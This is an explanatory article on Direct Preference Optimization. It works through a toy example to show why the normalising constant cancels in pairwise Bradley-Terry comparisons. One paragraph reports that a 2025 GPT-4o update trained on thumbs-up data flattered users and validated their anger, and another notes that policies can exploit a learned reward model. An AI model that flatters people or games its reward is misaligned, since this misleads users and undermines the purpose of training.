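# Why the normalising constant cancels under the Bradley-Terry preference model, and which kinds of feedback keep the cancellation

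## What is being trained, and on what kinds of feedback?

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The corpus contains both good and bad answers, and the model can produce either. Developers therefore add a later phase of training, in which people judge the model's responses and the training makes the better-judged ones more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first turns the judgements into a numerical score and then trains the model to score highly. In 2023 a group based mostly at Stanford published a shorter method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the judgements without a separate scoring model. DPO works because the normalising constant, a sum that nobody can compute in practice, cancels when people judge responses in pairs. Lambert's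 *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

People also judge responses in other ways, such as with a thumbs up or a star rating, and these judgements are often easier to collect than pairs. Whether the normalising constant also cancels for them depends on the details of the training method.

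### The policy and its starting point

A prompt x is the text a user submits, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, gives the probability of a whole response as the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, and in this case the action is an entire response.

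Feedback training rarely starts from the raw text predictor. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate responses that hired labellers had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference policy, π_ref, and the later training penalises the policy for moving away from it.

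A toy case makes the quantities concrete. Suppose that the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and that only three responses exist.

| Response | Text | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It reflects the colour of the sea." | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | "Air scatters sunlight." | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches us from the whole sky." | 0.2 | 2 |

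The reference policy gives the wrong answer half the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) motivates feedback training with such a case, in which a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold but should not assert it in half of its answers.

The last column holds the reward r(x,y), a number that expresses how good response y is for prompt x. In the toy case the rewards are stipulated, but with real people nobody can observe them. Economists face the same difficulty with utility. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes their usual workaround, which is to infer the utility of one item over another from how often a person chooses it. The slides equate utility in such choice models with reward in reinforcement learning.

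### The feedback formats

A labeller could judge the three responses in any of the following formats.

| Feedback format | What the labeller sees | One possible judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A and C | C is better than A |
| Ranking | A, B and C | C first, B second, A third |
| Thumbs up or down | B alone | Thumbs up |
| Star rating | B alone | Three stars out of five |

A comparison or ranking involves at least two responses to the same prompt, while a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or rating concerns a single response. Some interfaces also let the labeller declare a tie. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.

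Comparisons became the standard partly because people are poor at giving absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues noted that in early experiments people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. They reported this in a footnote without figures, so it is practitioners' experience more than a measured result. Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later collected several kinds of feedback at once. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, rated overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a response contained made-up information. Only the rankings went into the reward model's loss, split into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yielded six pairs and a ranking of nine yielded 36. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF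 that almost everyone still trains on pairs, each reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings separately.

Single-response feedback is useful mainly because it is easier to obtain. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), who propose a training method for thumbs-style labels in *KTO*, argue that comparisons are scarce and expensive, whereas labels marking a response as desirable or undesirable are more abundant and quicker to collect. A chat product gathers such labels from its users. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to an update of GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives the early assessment that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened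 the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Easily collected feedback can evidently carry its own bias, though OpenAI changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

### From comparisons to rewards

To get from "C is better than A" to numbers, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce judgements. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of all kinds. Let two responses to the same prompt have rewards r₁ and r₂. Under the model, a labeller prefers the first response with probability

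P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. The probability σ(r₁ − r₂) is equal to e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

In the toy case, the labeller prefers B to A with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.731 and C to A with probability σ(2 − 0) = 0.881. The labeller also prefers C to B with probability 0.731, because their rewards also differ by 1. The difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller prefers the higher-reward response, so a difference of 2 gives odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1.

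The model thus allows for labellers who sometimes pick the worse response, and real labellers do disagree. Those who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, compared with 25% for random guessing.

People also depart from the model in ways other than random error. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single reward, so if B usually beats A and C usually beats B, then C must usually beat A. Lambert objects that human preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, that they drift over time and depend on framing, and that they combine several qualities that the model compresses into one number. These objections seem right about people. They make Bradley-Terry an approximation, so every result that relies on it is also approximate.

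The first stage of RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from the reference policy by replacing or extending the final layer. For each comparison, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

A reward model that assigns C and A the same reward has a loss of 0.693 on the judgement that C is better than A. The loss falls to 0.127 with the rewards in the table and rises to 2.127 if those two rewards are swapped. Training on this judgement alone would keep widening the gap between C and A. Over many judgements, occasional votes for A counteract this, and if C wins 88.1% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 2. The frequencies of people's choices therefore determine the differences between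 the fitted rewards.

### From rewards to a policy

Training the policy only to maximise the reward model's score tends to go wrong. The reward model was trained on a limited range of responses, and a policy that moves far outside that range can produce text that scores highly but has little merit. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. In their writing-style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labellers judged only the style. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

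The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where Σ_y denotes a sum over all responses and log is the natural logarithm. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over responses that the policy itself produces. It equals zero when the distributions are identical and is positive otherwise. The order of the two distributions matters, which is one reason why KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. A policy that always gives response C has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.609 from the reference policy. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because the reference policy produces A and B while the new policy never does.

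The training objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward for responses sampled from the policy, and training averages the whole expression over prompts. The coefficient β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. The toy case uses β = 1, and the table below compares three policies at that value and at a much smaller one.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
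|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.025 | 1.273 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 1.839 |

With β = 1, always giving the best response, C, scores worse than changing nothing. The middle policy, which favours C but still sometimes answers A or B, scores best of the three. With β = 0.1, the policy that always answers C scores best. Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell short.

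Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a penalty of this type, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the same course that training recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, are dropping it. Lambert links this change to the spread of rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer is correct, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. DPO needs the penalty, because without it the reference policy disappears from the objective and the method can't be derived.

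The second stage of RLHF maximises this objective by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each response's score includes the penalty, a deduction of β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Rafailov and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent cannot be used on the objective, because a response consists of discrete tokens and one cannot differentiate through the choice of tokens.

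The two-stage procedure works. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the procedure is cumbersome because the policy has to generate fresh text throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe it as quite unstable in practice. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it requires four models in memory at the same time, while DPO requires two. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion even for their largest policy.

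This process uses the labellers' judgements to set the policy's probabilities, and the reward model is only an intermediate step. Its rewards are derived from the judgements, and the developer no longer needs them once training ends and the policy is deployed. Could the policy be fitted to the judgements directly, without a reward model?

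## What is the normalising constant, and why can it not be computed?

Fitting a policy directly to people's judgements requires knowing how the policy relates to the rewards behind those judgements. The training objective determines this relation, because for any given rewards it has exactly one best policy, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt x, the objective is

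J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Since r(x,y) equals β log e^(r(x,y)/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β))].

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the weights π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) added up to one, but they generally don't. Their sum is the normalising constant, or partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β).

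Dividing every weight by Z(x) produces a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The weights are therefore equal to Z(x) π*(y|x). Substituting this into the objective, and taking log Z(x) out of the sum, gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and it equals zero only when π and π* are identical. So π* is the unique optimal policy, and the objective's value at π* is β log Z(x). This proof assumes that π can be any distribution. A neural network has a limited number of parameters, shared across all prompts, so in practice training only approximates π*.

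The formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to work including Peters and Schaal's 2007 paper on robot control, a 2019 reinforcement learning method by Peng and colleagues, and papers on language models by Korbak and colleagues (2022) and Go and colleagues (2023). The formula has the form of a Gibbs measure in statistical physics, where the name "partition function" comes from, with the reward as negative energy and β as the temperature.

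Each answer's probability under the optimal policy is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The calculation below uses the three answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | e^(reward) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
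| B (reward 1) | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C (reward 2) | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The best attainable value of the objective is log 2.793 = 1.027. The policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 1.025, within 0.002 of the optimum, and its KL divergence from π* is also 0.002. The policy that always answers C scored 0.391, and its KL divergence from π* is 0.637. The optimal policy still gives the wrong answer, A, about 18% of the time. With β = 1, removing the rest of A's probability would increase the penalty more than the reward.

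### What β log Z(x) measures

*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper on training with written feedback, describes log Z(x) as the theoretical ceiling on performance under the KL constraint. This ceiling applies to the expected reward minus the KL penalty. The expected reward alone can be higher. In the toy case, the expected reward under π* is 1.350 and the penalty is 0.323.

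The ceiling lies between two quantities that are easier to picture. It can't be lower than the reference policy's mean reward, because leaving the policy unchanged earns that mean and incurs no penalty. It can't be higher than the maximum reward either, because no policy's expected reward exceeds the maximum and the penalty only subtracts. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the exact distance from the lower end:

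β log Z(x) = (mean reward of π_ref) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π*).

In the toy case this is 0.700 + 0.327 = 1.027. Training can add at most the second term, 0.327, to the objective on this prompt.

The value of β determines where between the two ends the ceiling falls.

| β | Z | β log Z | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.076 | 0.731 | 0.465, 0.308, 0.227 |
| 1 | 2.793 | 1.027 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
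| 0.1 | 9.7 × 10⁷ | 1.839 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 |

When β is large, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy, and β log Z approaches the mean reward, 0.7. When β is small, the optimal policy concentrates on the best response, and β log Z approaches the maximum reward, 2. (The maximum covers only responses that the reference policy can produce. If π_ref gives a response zero probability, so does π*.)

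In reinforcement learning, the optimal value function gives the best value attainable from a given starting point. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore write β log Z(x) as V*(x) in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, and trace the expression to earlier work on "soft" reinforcement learning.

### Too many responses to add up

Z is easy to compute for three responses, but a language model can produce vastly more. If its vocabulary holds V tokens, there are V^T sequences of T tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion responses of two tokens and about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a tiny reference probability, but no simple rule identifies in advance which ones contribute significantly to the sum, and the reward model must evaluate the response in each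 term separately.

Despite its many terms, Z(x) could be estimated by sampling, because it is the mean of e^(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z(x) therefore depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. One could draw n responses, score each of them, and average e^(r/β).

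### Why sampling does poorly

This average is hard to estimate because the exponential lets rare high rewards dominate it. Suppose β = 0.1, one response in a million has reward 2, and all the others have reward 0. The rare response adds 10⁻⁶ × e^20, or about 485, to Z, while the others together add about 1. A sample of a thousand responses will miss the rare one 99.9% of the time, giving an estimate of 1 when the true value is about 486.

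All thousand values in such a sample are identical, so nothing in the sample reveals the error. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. People often stop sampling once the variance estimated from the sample is small. The paper shows that the estimated variance will very probably fall below the chosen tolerance within a number of samples that depends only on that tolerance, however hard the problem is.

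Each response's share of the sum Z(x) equals its probability under the optimal policy π*. In the toy case, C makes up 20% of the reference policy's responses but 53% of Z when β = 1, and more than 99.9% when β = 0.1. A good estimate of Z therefore needs a sample that includes the responses that are likely under π*. The further π* is from the reference policy, the less often the reference policy produces those responses.

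Matrenok and colleagues calculate the cost for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In an appendix they derive the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimate, which is its expected value divided by its standard deviation:

√n / √(e^(σ²/β²) − 1).

A ratio of one is a modest target, since the noise is then as large as the quantity itself. Reaching it takes about e^(σ²/β²) samples. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, this is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. Matrenok and colleagues round this loosely to approximately 10^40 samples per prompt, which would yield a ratio of only 0.02, though the difference has no practical importance.

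For these rewards, the true β log Z(x) is σ²/(2β), which is 5 standard deviations above the mean reward. An estimate from a sample can never exceed the highest reward in that sample. The highest of a thousand normally distributed rewards is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9, so even a million responses to one prompt would usually give an estimate that is too low. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, note that the estimate approaches the highest sampled reward as β approaches zero.

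The variance formula overstates the number of samples needed, because variance is sensitive to extreme values, even ones so rare that they hardly affect a typical estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that roughly e^(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) samples are both necessary and sufficient, and their result covers estimating normalising constants. For normally distributed rewards, the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), half the exponent in the variance formula. With σ = 1, the two approaches compare as follows.

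| β | Samples for a signal-to-noise ratio of one | e^(KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 7 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^5 |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10^43 | 5 × 10^21 |

The last column gives only orders of magnitude. At β = 0.1 the theorem fixes the exponent only to within about 10, so e^40 and e^60 are both consistent with it. Even e^40 is more than 10^17 responses for a single prompt.

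These numbers depend on the assumption that rewards remain normally distributed far into the tail, since the typical reward under π* would be ten standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. A real reward model may never output such a score. Matrenok and colleagues reply that any distribution with an infinite right tail behaves the same way or worse. That seems too strong, because a tail thinner than the normal one would need fewer samples. The exponents are best read as an illustration of how quickly the number of samples needed grows as β falls. Matrenok and colleagues describe β values of around 0.1 or lower as typical.

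Sampling can work when rewards have a low upper limit and β is large. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, train models on mathematics problems, where a response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, then

Z(x) = 1 − p + p e^(1/β),

and only p is unknown. They set β = 1/2, which keeps Z between 1 and 7.4, and estimate it from eight responses per prompt. The resulting models were about as accurate as those trained with standard reinforcement learning methods. Training was faster, by a factor of two at best.

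Brantley and colleagues' analysis requires p to stay above some positive minimum. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 43% of cases, and the estimate of β log Z is then 0 when the true value is 0.25. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of this size is tolerable. They also switch to β = 0.001 for training, so the constant they estimate is not the one in their final objective. Their results show that a rough, smoothed substitute can be good enough for right-or-wrong rewards, but not that anyone can estimate the exact constant at a small β.

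One could also draw the samples from a policy closer to π* and correct for the change of source. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest choosing the sampling distribution this way to reduce the divergence, but a policy close to π* is what training is supposed to produce. A lower bound on Z(x) is easier to obtain, because the objective value of any policy is at most β log Z(x), and one can estimate that value from the policy's own responses. The gap between the objective value and β log Z(x) is β KL(π ‖ π*), which again involves the unknown constant.

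Another option is to change the rewards so that their distribution is known and Z(x) has an exact formula, as Matrenok and colleagues do for numerical scores.

### Why reinforcement learning can ignore the constant

PPO can optimise the same objective without computing Z(x) because it learns from responses the current policy has just generated.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters θ along an estimated gradient, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Each sampled response contributes its score (the reward minus the penalty) multiplied by ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x), the change in parameters that would make that response more likely. Suppose that one subtracts from every score a prompt-only term b(x), a quantity that depends on the prompt and not on the response. On average, this changes the gradient by −b(x) times

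Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y|x) = ∇_θ 1 = 0.

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The second holds because the probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The expected gradient is therefore the same for any b(x), including β log Z(x).

In the toy case, suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, and its probabilities come from exponentiating the three parameters and dividing each result by the sum of all three. As C's parameter increases, log π(C) changes at the rate 1 − π(C), while log π(A) and log π(B) each change at the rate −π(C). At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so π(C) = 0.2 and these rates are 0.8 and −0.2. Their average over the policy's own responses is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.

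| | A | B | C | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | | |
| Contribution with the plain reward | 0 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.456 |
| Contribution with log Z = 1.027 subtracted | 0.205 | 0.005 | 0.778 | 0.26 | 0.075 |

The expected gradient is 0.26 in both rows, but subtracting log Z reduces the variance to about a sixth. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without the normalising term the gradient can be so noisy that learning becomes unstable. Practitioners therefore subtract a substitute for log Z, such as the output of a separate network trained to predict the value, or the reward of a human-written response to the same prompt. The substitute can be crude, because an error in a term that depends only on the prompt adds noise to the gradient without changing its average. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 in the toy case, for example, lowers the variance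 to 0.160.

The argument fails when the responses don't come from the policy being trained. Suppose the policy is still the reference policy but learns from a stored dataset in which half the responses are C. The average rate for C's parameter is now 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3. Subtracting 1.027 from every score therefore shifts the average gradient by −0.308, and the size of the shift depends on the number subtracted. Richemond and colleagues, who train on stored single responses, note that their gradient would be biased if they removed the value term or replaced it with an arbitrary function of the prompt. They therefore train a second network to learn the value.

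Large-scale reinforcement learning meets the condition only approximately. Zhang describes systems in which separate machines generate responses from outdated copies of the policy while training continues. Ritter and colleagues add that the generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same response, even with identical parameters. Both papers propose methods that account for the constant instead of relying on fresh samples.

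DPO trains on a fixed set of responses that people have already judged, most of which the current policy did not write, so DPO cannot ignore the constant on these grounds.

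## Why does the constant vanish when two responses are compared?

The formula for the optimal policy turns rewards into probabilities. DPO inverts the formula to express a response's reward in terms of its probability under that policy. This expression still contains the normalising constant, but the constant cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's.

### Inverting the formula

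The optimal policy is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written r̂(x,y). It is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference policy does, and negative if the probability is lower. Anyone who had π* could calculate it from two probabilities. The second term depends only on the prompt and still contains the sum that nobody can compute.

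Now take two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt. The difference between their rewards is

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = [r̂(x,y₁) + β log Z(x)] − [r̂(x,y₂) + β log Z(x)]

= r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂).

The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but this difference, so the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ is

σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

*Lecture 6* of Lambert's RLHF course does the same calculation with the other form of the model, e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Each exponential contains the factor e^(β log Z(x)), which equals Z(x)^β. This factor appears in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator, so it cancels.

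The three answers to "Why is the sky blue?" confirm the result. With β = 1, log Z is 1.027.

| Response | Optimal probability ÷ reference probability | Implicit reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 ÷ 0.5 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.292 ÷ 0.3 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.529 ÷ 0.2 | 0.973 | 2 |

Every implicit reward is 1.027 below the corresponding reward, so the implicit rewards of B and A still differ by exactly 1, and those of C and A by exactly 2. The probability that the labeller prefers C to A is therefore still σ(2) = 0.881.

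Only β log Z(x) cancels. The reward remains in the equation, written as a function of the policy, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that the reward cancels or that DPO has no reward model. The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, makes the same point, which Lambert remarks that people often miss.

### The DPO loss

The equation above concerns π*, which nobody has. DPO puts the policy being trained, π_θ, in its place and adjusts the parameters θ until the predicted probabilities fit the labellers' choices. For a comparison with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

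−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output.

The substitution is legitimate because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. If we put r̂ into the definition of the normalising constant, the exponential turns into the ratio π_θ/π_ref, and the sum becomes

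Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1.

The formula for the optimal policy then gives π_θ. When DPO fits the policy to the comparisons, it therefore also fits a reward function whose optimal policy is already known, so it doesn't need a reinforcement learning stage.

Each comparison requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. The responses already exist, so neither model has to generate text. The reference policy never changes, so developers can calculate its log-probabilities before training starts. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

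The smaller the coefficient β, the further the policy must move from the reference policy to express a given preference. A reward difference of 2 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 2/β. The odds of C against A must therefore rise, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of e² (about 7.4) when β = 1 and e^20 (about 485 million) when β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

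### What each step of training does

Let u be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference policy is fixed, so only the two log-probabilities under π_θ change with θ. The gradient of the loss is therefore

−β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) [∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

(The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the preferred and rejected responses in its derivation of this formula. The main text has them the right way round.)

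Training moves the parameters opposite to this gradient. The bracket gives the direction that most quickly widens the gap between the two log-probabilities. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the policy's implicit reward is higher for the response the labeller rejected. The weight is 0.881 when the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.119 when it is lower by 2. The coefficient β scales the whole step and also appears in the implicit rewards.

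The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation, the resulting model produced text such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. They attribute the failure to lowering probabilities without constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the unweighted loss can keep falling as long as training pushes rejected responses down. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two responses widens.

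In the toy case, suppose again that the policy has one adjustable parameter per response. Training starts with π_θ equal to the reference policy, so all the implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. A labeller prefers C to A. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the update adds 0.5 to C's parameter, subtracts 0.5 from A's and leaves B's unchanged.

| | A | B | C | Loss on "C is better than A" |
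|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| Probability after | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.313 |
| Implicit reward after | −0.431 | 0.069 | 0.569 | |

B's probability rises even though the labeller never saw B, because the probabilities must add up to one. (In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so the effect on other responses is harder to predict.) The gap between C and A is now 1, and another vote for C would have a weight of only 0.269.

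As in reward-model training, votes for A push in the opposite direction. Over many comparisons, the pushes balance when C's implicit reward is 2 higher than A's, which is the true difference.

### Rewards that differ only by a prompt-only term

DPO recovers only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to the sky question would leave the comparisons unchanged, so no amount of comparison data could reveal the shift. We need to check that the policy doesn't depend on such a shift.

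Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if they differ only by a prompt-only term:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x) for some function f.

The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, but it must be the same for all responses to a given prompt. This rule puts each reward function in exactly one class. Two short proofs show that the members of a class are interchangeable for DPO.

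**Equivalent rewards give the same comparison probabilities.** For any two responses to a prompt,

r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = [r(x,y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + f(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂),

and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference.

**Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy.** Under r′, the expected reward of a policy on prompt x is

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) + f(x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) + f(x),

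because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The KL penalty does not involve the reward. Every policy's objective value therefore rises by the same f(x), and the best policy stays the best. The closed form leads to the same conclusion: adding f(x) multiplies each weight π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) by e^(f(x)/β), which multiplies Z(x) by the same factor and leaves the quotient unchanged.

The following reward functions for the toy case belong to one class.

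| Rewards of A, B, C | P(C preferred to A) | Z, with β = 1 | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.881 | 2.793 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.881 | 61,526 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |

Both statements also hold in reverse. If two reward functions give the same probability for every comparison, all their reward differences must agree, because σ never takes the same value twice, so the functions can differ only by a prompt-only term. If two reward functions have the same optimal policy, the inverted formula gives them the same implicit reward, so they too can differ only by a prompt-only term. Each class therefore corresponds to exactly one set of comparison probabilities and exactly one optimal policy. Knowing all the comparison probabilities would determine the policy, but a finite set of judgements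 gives only an estimate of them.

### The member of the class that DPO selects

The loss restricts DPO to reward functions of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that every class contains a reward function of this form if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and β is positive. Under these conditions, DPO can still represent the class that best explains the labellers' choices.

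To prove it, take any reward function r in the class and subtract β log Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so the result is still in the class. The result equals β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) by the inverted formula, so it has the required form.

There is only one such member. Suppose that r and r + f both have the form, with policies π and π′. Then β log(π′/π_ref) = β log(π/π_ref) + f(x), which rearranges to

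π′(y|x) = π(y|x) e^(f(x)/β).

Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = e^(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be zero.

DPO selects the member whose normalising constant is one, as in the last row of the table. Its β log Z(x) is therefore zero, so the best attainable value of the training objective under this reward is zero on every prompt. Ordinary reward models need a separate convention to fix their level, and Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that shifted the rewards to average zero. DPO fixes the level by requiring the probabilities to sum to one.

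In the toy case, we can find the missing number from the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the comparisons show only that B's reward is 1 above A's and C's is 2 above A's. Let a be A's unknown implicit reward. With β = 1, the policy's probabilities are 0.5e^a, 0.3e^(a+1) and 0.2e^(a+2), which sum to 2.793e^a. Setting this sum to one gives a = −log 2.793 = −1.027.

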